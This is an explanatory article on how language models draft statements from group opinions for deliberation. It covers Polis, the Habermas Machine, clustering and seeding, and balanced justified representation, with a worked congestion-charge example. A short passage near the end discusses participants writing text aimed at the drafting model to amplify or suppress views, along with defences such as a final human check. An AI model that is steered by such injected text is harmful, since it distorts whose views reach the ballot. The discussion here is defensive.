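# Drafting AI-written statements from minority opinions and critique rounds: does the substance survive the vote?

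## What is a slate of AI-drafted statements, and where can a minority's view drop out?

A slate of AI-drafted statements is a set of short texts on a contested question. A language model writes them from a group's opinions, and the group's members vote on them. "Slate" can refer to the candidate slate, which is the set of statements that go to the vote, or to the result slate, which is the set the process returns at the end if it returns more than one. Both belong to online deliberation, a family of methods for finding out what many people think about a policy, and where they agree, without gathering them in one room.

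Older tools of this kind use text that participants write themselves. On Polis, participants post comments on a policy question and vote to agree or disagree with each other's comments. The software groups voters with similar voting records and scores each comment by multiplying together its approval rates in the groups (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*). On Remesh, a related platform, the organisers usually fix the groups in advance, and a comment's score is its lowest approval rate in any group. Polis informed Taiwan's national rules on ridesharing, and the United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya.

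Since 2022, researchers have used language models to draft statements from people's opinions. In seconds, a model can merge many opinions into a sentence that none of the participants had thought of. But a minority's position may never get into any candidate statement, or a statement that includes it may lose the vote to a blander one.

### From written opinions to a result

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts and revises one group statement, follows the usual steps, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each participant writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. From these paragraphs, a model drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that vary in wording and in how they combine the opinions. A second model predicts how much each participant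 would agree with each draft, based on what that person wrote. The system turns the predictions into rankings, and an aggregation rule (the rule that converts individual ratings or rankings into a choice) picks a winner. Participants see the winner or the top few drafts, vote, and can write criticisms, which the system uses to produce another draft.

The votes may come from people, from predictions, or from both in turn. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which the machine samples 16 drafts, keeps the one that wins on predicted rankings, and does this four times. The participants then rank the four winners, without ever reading the other 60 drafts.

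Some processes end with a single statement meant to be acceptable to the whole group. Others end with several statements, each representing a different part of the group, and these may contradict one another. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed the second approach, and *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended it.

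Having a model write the options differs from voting on a fixed list. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break, so an intermediate arrangement could not win even if more people would have supported it. When a model writes the options, the intermediate arrangement can appear on the ballot, but nobody has stated a preference about it yet. Fish and colleagues therefore divide the model's work into two kinds of query. In a generative query, the model is asked to write the statement that best satisfies a given group under a stated measure. In a discriminative query, it is asked to predict how one participant would rate a given statement. When they tested discriminative queries on 100 US residents' views about abortion, the predictions missed the real ratings by an average of 0.93 on a seven-level scale.

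The change also gives participants less control over what they vote on. A Polis user who finds her view missing can type it in and let others vote on it. When only the model writes the candidate statements, her view reaches the ballot only if the model includes it.

### Ten people and a congestion charge

Suppose ten participants disagree, six to four, about a congestion charge. The six want the city to charge every private car that enters the centre, while the four want no charge until new bus lines reach the outer districts. A model drafts three candidate statements. M states the majority's plan, D states the minority's, and V says that the city should balance mobility and clean air.

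Participants rate each candidate from 0 to 6. Everyone gives their own side's statement a 6, the other side's a 1, and V a 5.

| Candidate | Each of the six | Each of the four | Mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (charge every car) | 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| D (buses first) | 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 1 |
| V (balance both aims) | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The mean for M is (6 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 4.0, and for D it is (4 × 6 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 3.0. V wins on the average, and it wins by more on the lowest rating, where M and D both score 1. V also wins under the Polis and Remesh formulas. If a rating of 4 or more counts as approval, V has 100% approval in both camps. M and D each have 0% approval in one camp, so for each statement the product and the minimum of its two approval rates are both zero.

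Whether V beats M depends on the majority's share, p. M's mean is 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p, which is below V's 5.0 as long as p is under 0.8. With a majority of nine to one, M would average 5.5 and beat V. D has a lower average than M as long as its supporters are the minority. D would also lose under a rule that counted only first choices, which would pick M by six votes to four.

V's rating of 5 matters too, and it depends partly on the question participants answer. Fish and colleagues, whose 0-to-6 scale is used here, asked how well a statement captured the participant's viewpoint, with answers from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". They chose these levels so that people could distinguish a statement they broadly agree with from one that matches their view in detail. A participant answering that question might well give V a 3, since it leaves out everything they care about. If all of them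 did, M would win on the average, 4.0 to 3.0, but V would still win on the lowest rating, 3 to 1.

### Loss in drafting

If the model reads all ten opinions at once and writes only M, V and variants of them, D is not on the slate, so no voting rule can select it.

Some evidence suggests that language models capture minority opinions less well when they condense many opinions in one pass. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes their lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Language models then summarised the opinions, and an evaluator model trained on human judgments scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower on the opinions of people who placed themselves in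 a minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. In a control test that used a related definition of minority, random groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the pattern.

These gaps are modest, and the evaluator's scores correlate with human scores at only about 0.48. The study also shows that "minority" can mean different things. The researchers made a second list, this time of people whose text was unusual among those who took the same stance or wrote on the same theme. Most of the models scored lower on average on these opinions too, but the two lists had less than a tenth of their members in common. Many people who feel outnumbered write what plenty of others write, and many with a rare argument don't know it is rare. The minority in the congestion-charge case is simpler, because four people hold an identifiable position that everyone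 can see.

Sometimes the drafting instructions favour the majority. The prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) calls for a single consensus view and describes the model's duty as summarising all opinions while "respecting the decision of the majority". It also calls for substantive arguments from every valid opinion, so the statement may include a minority's reasons, but it is unlikely to argue for the minority's conclusion.

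Filtering answers before the drafting stage can have a similar effect. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 process in which more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered prompts and voted on each other's answers. Software selected the answers with strong agreement across the groups, and a language model turned those into polished statements for a final vote. The organisers wanted common ground, and the filter stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also makes a demand supported by only one side unlikely to reach the model. In the congestion charge example, such a filter would remove both M and D, and the model would write only from what both camps had already approved.

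### Loss in selection

A minority's statement can also reach the ballot intact and lose the vote. D does so in the table above, even though the model is unbiased and the count is correct. It loses because of the aggregation rule and because the minority is outnumbered six to four. Chooi and colleagues make the same complaint about the Schulze method, the ranked voting rule used in the Habermas Machine, which they say can override a minority's preferences to satisfy even a slight majority. When predictions replace votes, a draft can also lose because of predicted ratings that its supporters would not have given.

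Designers have tried three countermeasures, which act at different stages. Seeding acts at the drafting stage, where the model writes a candidate from the opinions of one chosen group, usually a dissenting one, instead of from everyone's. If the model reads only the opinions of the four opponents of an immediate charge, it should produce D or something close to it, but seeding doesn't change D's mean of 3.0.

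Guaranteed representation applies to the selection of statements. The process returns several statements, and every sufficiently large group must get one that it rates highly. The formal version of this condition is balanced justified representation. Fish and colleagues define it over every statement that someone could write, so the guarantee also applies to drafting. A process can fail the condition because it never drafts the statement a large group would have preferred.

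In a critique round, participants write objections to a draft and the model rewrites it. This gives the four a second chance to get their view into a draft, whether D was never written or was written and lost. They can object that V does not mention buses, and the model can add a sentence about them. The rewritten drafts then go through another selection, and that sentence can drop out if a draft without it scores better.

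### Endorsement and substance

V has the best ratings of the three candidates, but a city official could not tell from it whether to install any cameras. It lacks substantive content, meaning a claim specific enough that some participant could reject it. "Charge every private car" has such content, since the four reject it, and so does "No charge before the buses run." V is a vague statement, one that people agree with because it commits to little. Whether a statement has substantive content depends on who is taking part. A participant who thought that clean air was none of the city's business could reject V, and in that group V would have substantive content.

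In *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation* (2025), an article for the Catalan peace institute ICIP, Luke Thorburn, one of the researchers on the peacebuilding project, describes the temptation to settle for vague agreement. Negotiators who cannot agree on how to divide benefits and burdens may agree that the division should be fair, and leave the dispute for later. Ranking statements by their approval across groups can also reward statements that leave the dispute unresolved. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on projects that OpenAI funded to gather public input on AI, raises a similar worry that values may become less useful for action as they become more universal.

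A statement can be vague when it is drafted, before anyone votes. In early tests, Fish and colleagues found that their model sometimes took no position and wrote only that abortion is a controversial subject on which opinions differ. They built a filter to catch such drafts, but it flagged none in the final pilot.

Including several statements in a result slate doesn't by itself keep vague text out. Suppose the congestion-charge case had a second bland sentence, V′, which everyone also rates 5. If a participant's satisfaction is the sum of their ratings across the slate, V and V′ give each person 5 + 5 = 10, while M and D give 6 + 1 = 7. Fish and colleagues warn that a related approach, which spreads a person's claim to representation across several statements, leads to slates of "vague, inoffensive statements". Their own condition instead uses each person's rating of the one statement the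 process assigns to them. With two statements for ten people, each statement goes to five of them. If the slate is M and D, nine people get a statement they rate 6, while the sixth supporter of M gets D, which they rate 1. The bland pair gives everyone a statement they rate 5, but it fails the condition because the six supporters of M are numerous enough to claim a statement and all rate M higher than the one they got.

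A statement can therefore win high endorsement whether or not it says anything specific. In Konya and colleagues' project, the peacebuilders' top-ranked demand was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. This demand is very specific, and it had at least 90% agreement in each of the three participant groups. The same project also recorded shared values such as peace, equality and human life, and Thorburn concedes that some of these are vague in the way he describes. Agreement figures can't be used to distinguish specific statements from vague ones, so someone has to read each statement to see what it claims.

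The claim that vague statements do better with voters is also less certain than it sounds. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested it on real deliberation data in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They give a varied panel a statement and a set of concrete cases, and ask whether the statement permits each case. If the average share of "yes" judgments on a case is x, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when all agree and 1 when the panel splits evenly. The ambiguity score is the average over all cases. For example, if a nurse wants to drive into the centre before dawn without paying, the panel would agree that M forbids it but would have to guess under V.

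In four Polis datasets, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support across the two opinion groups. In data from the Habermas Machine experiments, the share of participants who strongly agreed fell as ambiguity rose. The share who slightly agreed or were neutral rose by about as much, and the share who disagreed hardly changed.

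That counts against the claim that votes favour vague text, but it does not settle the matter. Language models stood in for the panel in these tests, and their scores matched those of human panels only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48) on 20 texts in one policy area. Dong and colleagues did not check the scores against people on the Polis or Habermas data, and their comparison is observational. Both findings may also be true: ambiguity may give no advantage on average across a large pool of statements, many of them vague and unpopular, while a rule based on the mean or the lowest rating still picks V whenever the alternatives are M and D.

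## How are candidates drafted from dissenting positions?

A language model that drafts from everyone's opinions at once can use a dissenter's words and still drop what the dissenter wanted. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes an example picked at random from the model's statements on divisive questions. Three people answered whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One wanted lower limits because slower driving cuts pollution, fuel use and deaths. Another wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model's statement describes the current limits as appropriate and calls for stricter enforcement and more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. Two of the three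 people had asked for a lower limit somewhere, but the statement includes neither request. It keeps the first person's concerns about fuel use and pollution only as topics for public education.

### What a single pass leaves out

The gaps that *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found between people who felt outnumbered and everyone else come from one part of a larger project. For the main dataset, the researchers collected opinions from 300 US residents on each of ten questions, including tipping, refugee admissions and compulsory vaccination during epidemics. Eighteen language models summarised samples of 10 to 300 of these opinions in one pass. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary reflected it. The researchers trained their evaluator model on most of those ratings.

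The researchers looked for people with unusual opinions by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They sorted the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics, then searched each group for texts far from their 20 nearest neighbours. For tariffs, they counted the most isolated tenth of each stance group as the minority, 108 opinions in total. One person in this minority welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Among the AI opinions, the researchers found one from someone who uses AI to brew kombucha.

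Summaries reflected these isolated opinions less well than the rest, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap averaged 0.036 across all ten questions. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.05 to 0.1 apart on this criterion. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5, so more capable models did not close it.

The gap may partly reflect the evaluator, which could score unusual text lower regardless of what the summary contains. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would also reflect a rare view less fully, and many people would call that fair. A candidate statement has even less room than a summary because it has to take one position instead of reporting several.

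Bakker and colleagues tested more directly what happens to people whose opinions are withheld from the model. UK participants in groups of five each wrote an opinion on a policy question. The model then wrote 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest predicted average agreement. For some statements, the researchers gave the model only three or four of the five opinions, without telling the participants. All five people then rated every statement from 1 to 7 for both agreement and quality.

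People whose opinions the researchers had left out agreed with the text less, by 0.47 points on average (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be chance. This supports the explanation that the model wrote for the particular group rather than producing text that anyone would like.

Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest loss, but it probably understates what a dissenter loses. The experiment varied how many opinions the model read, not which side they came from. On about half of the questions, everyone in the group was on the same side, so leaving out one of five opinions should change little.

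### From opinions to groups

Seeding uses this sensitivity. Fish and colleagues and Boehmer and colleagues both have the model write a separate draft for each group their software detects, so the majority gets drafts too, and a minority gets one if the software detects it as a group.

The first step is to describe each participant in numbers. In the abortion pilot that Fish and colleagues ran in 2024, participants wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each. A model condensed each person's answers into bullet points about what mattered most to them, the details they gave and their background. The researchers then drew 50 bullet points at random from all participants' lists and had the model rate how well each one matched each participant, from 1 ("strongly goes against") to 7 ("strongly aligned"), with 4 for neutral or unknown. Each participant's 50 ratings served as coordinates, so people with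 similar ratings were close together.

In the congestion-charge case, suppose there are three such features: "wants buses before any charge", "wants every car charged" and "thinks the centre is too busy". Two opponents of an immediate charge might get ratings of (7, 2, 5) and (6, 1, 5), and a supporter (2, 7, 5). The two opponents are √(1² + 1² + 0²), or about 1.4, apart, while the first opponent and the supporter are √(5² + 5² + 0²), or about 7.1, apart. All three people have the same rating on the third feature, and if every feature were like that, the two camps would look the same.

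The random draw can therefore miss a minority's view before drafting begins. If one bullet point in a hundred mentions the bus lines, 50 draws will miss the subject about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), but they will almost never miss it if one in ten does. The software may still detect the group from other features on which its members agree, but it will have less information.

PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues' system for building result slates from ordinary text such as online comments, represents each participant in two ways. One is a text embedding of what they wrote. The other resembles the 50 ratings, except that the features come from a list of short statements meant to cover every issue raised. If that list includes each issue only once, a rare concern is as likely to be drawn as a common one. The two representations can fail in different ways, which is another reason to use both. If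 two people write about bus lines, one for waiting and one against, their text embeddings may be close together, but their ratings on "wants buses before any charge" would be far apart.

The next step is to group the participants. K-means clustering starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until little changes. Fish and colleagues use a balanced version that makes the clusters equal in size. For 100 participants and a final slate of five statements, it forms five clusters of 20. They also pick a few participants at random and take each one's nearest neighbours, giving two sets of five people and two sets of ten.

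The model writes one draft for each set. Software then predicts how every remaining participant would rate each draft and selects the one whose 20th-highest predicted rating is highest. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, removes those people, and starts again with the other 80. Later rounds have fewer clusters but the same four neighbour sets, so five rounds produce up to 35 new drafts for five places. Drafts that aren't selected stay in the pool for later rounds. In the pilot, the only statement in favour of making abortion illegal in most cases came from a cluster in the first round and was selected in the third. If the software had discarded unselected drafts after each round, the model would have had to write that position again.

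Boehmer and colleagues vary the group size with the length of the statement. In their tests on drug reviews, 80 people shared 160 words, or two words each, so a 20-word statement needed ten people. PROSE forms a group of the required size by taking a random person's nearest neighbours, or by starting with one person and adding whoever keeps the total distance smallest. Another variant adjusts the odds so that every participant has a similar chance of being in the chosen group. This should help people on the edge of the opinion map, who are seldom anyone's nearest neighbour.

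The same researchers built a simpler system for comparison, using affinity propagation, a clustering method that determines the number of clusters from the data. The system gave each cluster a statement with two words per member. One statement about a birth control pill was just "Deadly drug," the length allotted to a cluster of one person. It is specific enough to reject, but it leaves out the reason for the claim and what happened to the patient.

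### Why the model does not choose the groups

Fish and colleagues first tried a simpler design, in which they gave the model all the opinions and asked it to find 20 people who could agree and write their statement. The drafts barely changed when the researchers varied how many people the statement had to satisfy, although a text for five people should differ from a text for all 100. They then split the task into two stages, choosing a group and writing for it. The model struggled to choose a group but wrote well once it had one. Boehmer and colleagues found the same weakness and also gave the grouping to separate software.

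Neither team quantifies how badly the model chose groups, so the evidence on this point comes from the developers' experience. Both used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

There is more evidence about how well models write the drafts. Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four from their 100 participants and compared the model's drafts with the statements each group's members had written. They scored each text by the lowest predicted rating in the group. A single draft beat all four human statements 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than the others. The best of four drafts did so 79% of the time. The same kind of model wrote the drafts and predicted the ratings, so the ratings may be biased toward its style. The participants were also writing to express their own views and had no reason to look for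 common ground.

The system makes several attempts because one is often not enough, as a further test shows. The researchers took 80 of the 100 participants, drafted a statement from one person and that person's nine nearest neighbours, and checked the statement's 20th-highest predicted rating. In about half of 50 trials, that rating was close to the top of the scale after one attempt. Other attempts went badly, possibly because the ten people had concerns that few others shared. With four attempts from different starting points, the best draft was almost always close to the top.

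### Two ways to instruct the model

Once the groups exist, the wording of the instructions affects how much a draft commits to. In the 2024 pilot, Fish and colleagues told the model that it would be judged by how satisfied the least satisfied person was. The model had to include whatever everyone agreed on, even minor points. It could add points that most people supported if the others had not mentioned them and would probably agree. It had to leave out fundamental disagreements unless it could find wording that everyone would accept. Before writing, it had to list the shared views and the disagreements and count the people behind each. The final text had to sound like one person's opinion and could not use phrases such as "Opinions vary about..."

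Boehmer and colleagues instead ask for a "short, strong opinion that reflects a single, clear stance". The model must write in a personal, direct tone, avoid listing several viewpoints, go into great detail and stay within a word limit. The opinion should also reflect the group's thoughts, but the instructions don't mention the least satisfied member.

The two prompts should give similar results for a united group. If all four opponents of an immediate charge want buses first and agree on everything else, either prompt should produce D. If the four are split evenly over whether residents should eventually be exempt, the first prompt tells the model to leave out the exemption, so the draft is still D. The second encourages the model to take a side, which makes the draft more specific but loses some support from two of the four. If the model reads all ten opinions, the first prompt leads towards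 V, since V is what remains after removing every disagreement. The second could lead to M, which is clear but ignores four people.

Telling the model to be specific therefore protects a minority only if the grouping has already separated it from the majority. Telling the model to satisfy everyone is less likely to override a member of the group, but the statement has less content the more mixed the group is.

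PROSE also corrects for vagueness when it scores the drafts. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models rated short, generic statements too favourably when predicting what a participant would think. They added a second rating, for how many of the participant's own details the statement contains, and combined the two as follows:

score = agreement − (6 − specificity) / 5

Both ratings run from 1 to 6. A vague draft rated 5.5 for agreement and 1 for specificity scores 4.5, so it loses to a detailed draft rated 5 for both, which scores 4.8. But the deduction is at most one point, so a vague draft still wins if its agreement rating is more than a point higher. The developers can increase the deduction, but they have to judge how much agreement a group should give up for detail.

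### Group size and vague drafts

Fish and colleagues include the sets of five and ten because they expect smaller groups to be more united and to produce more specific statements. They don't measure the effect, but a simple example shows why size could matter. If each member independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a specific claim, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in a group of five, but only 12% in a group of 20. A model that must satisfy everyone will drop most such claims when it writes for 20 people. A large group can still get a specific statement if its members agree closely. If each of the 20 has only a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 67%.

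Drafting for a broad group can produce vague text even when the instructions forbid it. Boehmer and colleagues tested a version of PROSE that returned exactly five statements, so each covered about 16 of the 80 reviewers. The first statement on the birth control pill condemned it, the second recommended it, and two of the other three called it a "mixed bag" that worked wonders for some people and harmed others. The prompt had ruled out summary-style language and lists of viewpoints, but the model still wrote something close to a summary of a mixed group's views, before anyone had voted. The researchers also report that drafts get worse when the model has to write for too many people with diverse opinions.

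Procedures that remove satisfied participants after each round are especially likely to end with a mixed group. In the last round of the abortion pilot, only 20 people were left, and balanced clustering had to put them all in one cluster regardless of their views. The winning draft in that round came instead from a set of ten neighbours. It opposed abortion as a form of birth control, accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life, and called for more education. These claims are specific, but the statement leaves open the main question, whether abortion should be legal in other circumstances.

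Smaller groups also have a drawback, because a text that suits five people perfectly may appeal to nobody else, and a draft needs the support of 20 people to win a place in the pilot. How such a text would do under a bridging rule, which rewards approval across opposing groups, is a separate question.

### Who gets a draft

Seeding works best for a minority whose members hold a similar position and express it in similar terms. Neither kind of minority in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* fits that description well. The first kind is people who felt outnumbered. One who wrote, like many others, that they wanted more data on tariffs would be clustered with those others, and the resulting draft would represent a group that may not be a minority at all. The second kind is people whose texts are unusual. The kombucha brewer's nearest neighbours are probably not brewers, so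 a draft that satisfies all five will leave out the kombucha.

The analyst's settings also help to decide who counts. A search that labels the most isolated tenth of opinions as the minority will find one in any dataset, however united the participants are. Clustering has a similar problem with the number and size of the groups, and the ten people in the congestion-charge case show how much this can matter:

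| Clusters | Sizes | What happens to the four opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2, balanced | 5 and 5 | They share a cluster with a supporter of the charge |
| 2, unbalanced | 4 and 6 | They have a cluster to themselves |
| 3, balanced | 4, 3 and 3 | They have a cluster to themselves |
| 5, balanced | 2 each | They form two clusters and get two similar drafts |

With two balanced clusters, the model has to write for four people who want to wait and one who wants to charge every car now. Because it is told to satisfy the least satisfied person, it will probably avoid the timing of the charge and write something like V. The slate would then lack D, even though the process formed a cluster around its supporters. A group of three or four nearest neighbours around any one opponent would avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use several group sizes at once.

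Fish and colleagues suggest running the process for several slate sizes and keeping the result that fits best, as analysts often do to choose a number of clusters. Boehmer and colleagues avoid fixing the number in advance by giving the whole slate a word limit. They found that with exactly five statements, some people got one that suited them very poorly, which suggests that five was too few for the range of opinion. Their system also has a threshold, which for the drug reviews was normally at least ten words, and therefore five people, per statement. The researchers lifted this minimum only in the last stage of selection.

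Small groups can also fall below the threshold in a fixed slate. In the abortion pilot, 100 participants rated five example statements before the model drafted anything. About eight preferred the one that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but none of the five final statements took that position. The procedure worked as intended, since claiming a statement required 20 people, but it left a recognisable position with a definite legal rule unrepresented.

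### Distorted input and a human check

When software drafts statements from participants' text, participants have a reason to write strategically. A campaign could have many people submit nearly the same opinion. Their bullet points would then fill more of the pool from which the software draws its features, and their similar ratings would form the kind of tight cluster the software searches for. Clustering can't distinguish an organised campaign from a large group of people who happen to think alike. Checking that each submission comes from a different, eligible person helps against fake accounts but not against real people who coordinate, which they are usually free to do in a democracy.

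Participants could also write text addressed to the model instead of giving an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studies such attacks in simulations based on a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK, and treats their power to amplify or suppress views as dependent on the balance of opinion in the group. Seeding may make an attack on a single draft more effective, since one hostile text is a fifth of what the model reads when it drafts for five people and a hundredth when it drafts for everyone. But the damage should be more contained, because the other groups' drafts come from separate prompts.

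Fish and colleagues say that their process needs protection against such input before it is used for high-stakes decisions, and they propose a final check in which participants rate the finished slate alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no human-written statement showed that it breached balanced justified representation for some group large enough to claim a statement. Otherwise, they could run the process again or build a slate from the statements that people had actually rated. A corrupted model could still waste everyone's time, but it could not impose a slate that left such a group worse off than the human-written alternatives would.

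The check protects only groups that reach the quota. If the congestion-charge process returns two statements, a group needs five members, so the four opponents would need D to join them to block a slate. If it returns three, the quota is 3.3 and the four could block a slate on their own. One of them would also have to write a statement that the others rate highly, which may be hard for people who rely on the model because they struggle to put their position into words. Participants who coordinate their votes in the earlier stages could also do so in the check.

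If 100 participants each wrote a statement and rated everyone else's, they would have to give 9,900 ratings before rating the slate itself. Organisers could show each person a sample, but then they would have to estimate the missing ratings, and using a language model for that would bring back the dependence that the check is supposed to remove. The 2024 pilot did not try this check. The 100 people whose opinions went into the drafts never saw the finished statements, and a new sample of 100 rated them instead.

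## What does it take to guarantee every sizeable group a statement?

Seeding can put a minority's statement on the candidate slate, but the aggregation rule can still keep it off the result slate, so a guarantee must cover the whole process, from drafting to the final choice. Fish and colleagues built a framework for this called generative social choice, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. They first prove what a process achieves if the language model answers two kinds of query perfectly, then test how close a real model comes. The proofs don't depend on a particular model, so a better model brings the process closer to the guarantee.

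Generative social choice returns a slate of several statements, so its guarantee is about which groups are entitled to a statement on the slate. A process that returns one statement needs a different guarantee, such as the proportional veto core that Chooi and colleagues use.

### The two queries

In the formal model, each of n participants has a rating for every statement in a universe U. The universe contains every well-formed statement on the topic, whether or not anyone has written it. The rating uᵢ(α) measures how accurately and completely statement α expresses participant i's view. The process starts with only the list of participants and the number of statements to return, k. It learns everything else through queries:

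- The discriminative query Disc(i, α) returns uᵢ(α), participant i's rating of statement α.
- The generative query Gen(S, r) returns the statement in U whose r-th highest rating within the group S is as high as possible. If several statements tie, it may return any of them.

The rank r is the number of people the statement has to please. If r equals the size of S, only the lowest rating counts, so the query looks for a statement that everyone in S can accept. If r is 1, a statement that captures one member's view exactly is a perfect answer, even if everyone else dislikes it.

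Suppose U contained only M, D and V from the congestion-charge case, and S were all ten participants. Each statement's r-th highest rating would be:

| Rank r | M (charge every car) | D (buses first) | V (balance both aims) | Gen(S, r) returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | M or D |
| 5 or 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | M |
| 7 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | V |

V wins only if the statement has to please at least seven of the ten people. If it has to please fewer, a specific statement wins on the same ratings.

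### Balanced justified representation

A slate W of k statements satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if there is an assignment ω of participants to statements with two properties. It gives each statement n/k participants, rounded up or down. And there is no group S, statement α in U and rating level θ for which all of the following hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

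If a group is large enough to earn a statement and its members would all rate the same statement at θ or higher, at least one of them must get a statement they rate at θ or higher.

With ten participants and k = 5, the quota is 2. A slate could consist of V five times. (The definition allows repeats, which in practice would be differently worded statements of one position.) Everyone rates V 5. But all four opponents of an immediate charge would rate D 6, and any two of them meet the quota. At θ = 6, their rating of V is too low, so the slate fails. Two supporters of the charge could object in the same way by pointing to M.

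A slate with three copies of M and two of D passes. The six supporters fill the places for M, the four opponents fill the places for D, and everyone has a statement they rate 6, the top of the scale. No other slate made from these three statements passes, because fewer than three copies of M would leave at least two supporters with a statement they rate below 6, and fewer than two copies of D would do the same to at least two opponents. The copies are therefore divided in the same proportion as the participants.

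### How the process satisfies the condition

Fish and colleagues prove that Process 1, the round-by-round procedure behind the abortion pilot, always produces such a slate if the queries are perfect. In each of k rounds, it calls Gen(S, r), where S is everyone still without a statement and r is the quota, rounded up. It adds the resulting statement to the slate, assigns it to the people in S who rate it highest, and removes them from S. The number of people assigned in each round is the quota, rounded up or down so that the k groups add up to everyone.

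In the congestion-charge case with k = 5, M and D tie in the first round because at least two people rate each of them 6. If the query returns M, two supporters of the charge leave, and four people from each camp remain. Every later round also removes two people from one camp. However ties are broken, the process ends with three copies of M and two of D.

Suppose every member of a group that meets the quota rates some statement α at θ or higher. When the round in which the group's first member leaves begins, the whole group is still waiting, so α's r-th highest rating among the people waiting is at least θ. The generative query returns the statement that does best on this measure, so its r-th highest rating is also at least θ. The process assigns that statement to the people who rate it highest, all of whom rate it θ or higher. The first member to leave is one of them and has no complaint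 at level θ, so the group cannot object. This holds for any such group, statement and level, so the slate satisfies BJR.

The process needs only k generative queries and a manageable number of discriminative ones.

### Why older conditions were not enough

Justified representation (JR), the older condition that BJR strengthens, applies to yes-or-no approval. It requires that if everyone in a quota-sized group approves of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something on the slate. Fish and colleagues show the weakness of JR in an example with three participants and a slate of three statements. Two people approve only of α and α′, and the third approves only of β and β′. The slate α, β, β′ satisfies JR because the first two people can both count α as theirs, even though they are two thirds of the participants and get one third of the slate. BJR rules this slate out because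 each statement can represent only one person. One of the first two is therefore assigned β or β′ and can object alone, since the quota is 1.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, describe the same weakness when selecting seven of the participants' own opinions. Two very popular opinions may satisfy JR, leaving the other five places unconstrained. They also criticise BJR for allowing redundant opinions, which waste space on a short slate, and propose a variant that replaces near-duplicates where BJR permits it. In the congestion-charge slate, the second and third copies of M are redundant in this sense, but they also show the majority's size.

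Their yes-or-no version of BJR is stricter than the original. If everyone in a quota-sized group approves of an opinion, one of them must get that exact opinion, not just another they like. Taken literally, this can be impossible. If all participants approve of the same eight opinions, every slate of seven leaves one out, though any seven of the eight would meet the original condition.

### Why adding up ratings favours vague statements

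Other conditions repair JR by adding up each participant's ratings across the slate. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which full justified representation implies extended justified representation (EJR), which implies proportional justified representation (PJR).

*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) defines EJR in terms of what a group could buy with its proportional share of the budget. Each item in such a purchase counts for the lowest rating any member gives it. At least one member must get at least the total of these ratings from the actual slate.

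Fish and colleagues reject this approach because of an example with two people and two places. Each person has a specific statement that suits them and does nothing for the other, and there are two less specific statements that suit both fairly well:

| | First person's statement | Second person's statement | Shared statement 1 | Shared statement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
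| Second person | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two specific statements give each person a total of 3 + 0 = 3. The two shared ones give each person 2 + 2 = 4. Together the two people are entitled to the whole slate and could fill it with the shared statements, so EJR requires at least one of them to get 4, and the specific slate fails because both get only 3.

BJR leads to the opposite result. Its quota is 1, so either person can object alone. Anyone who gets a shared statement rates it 2 and can object by citing their own statement at θ = 3. Only the slate with both specific statements satisfies BJR.

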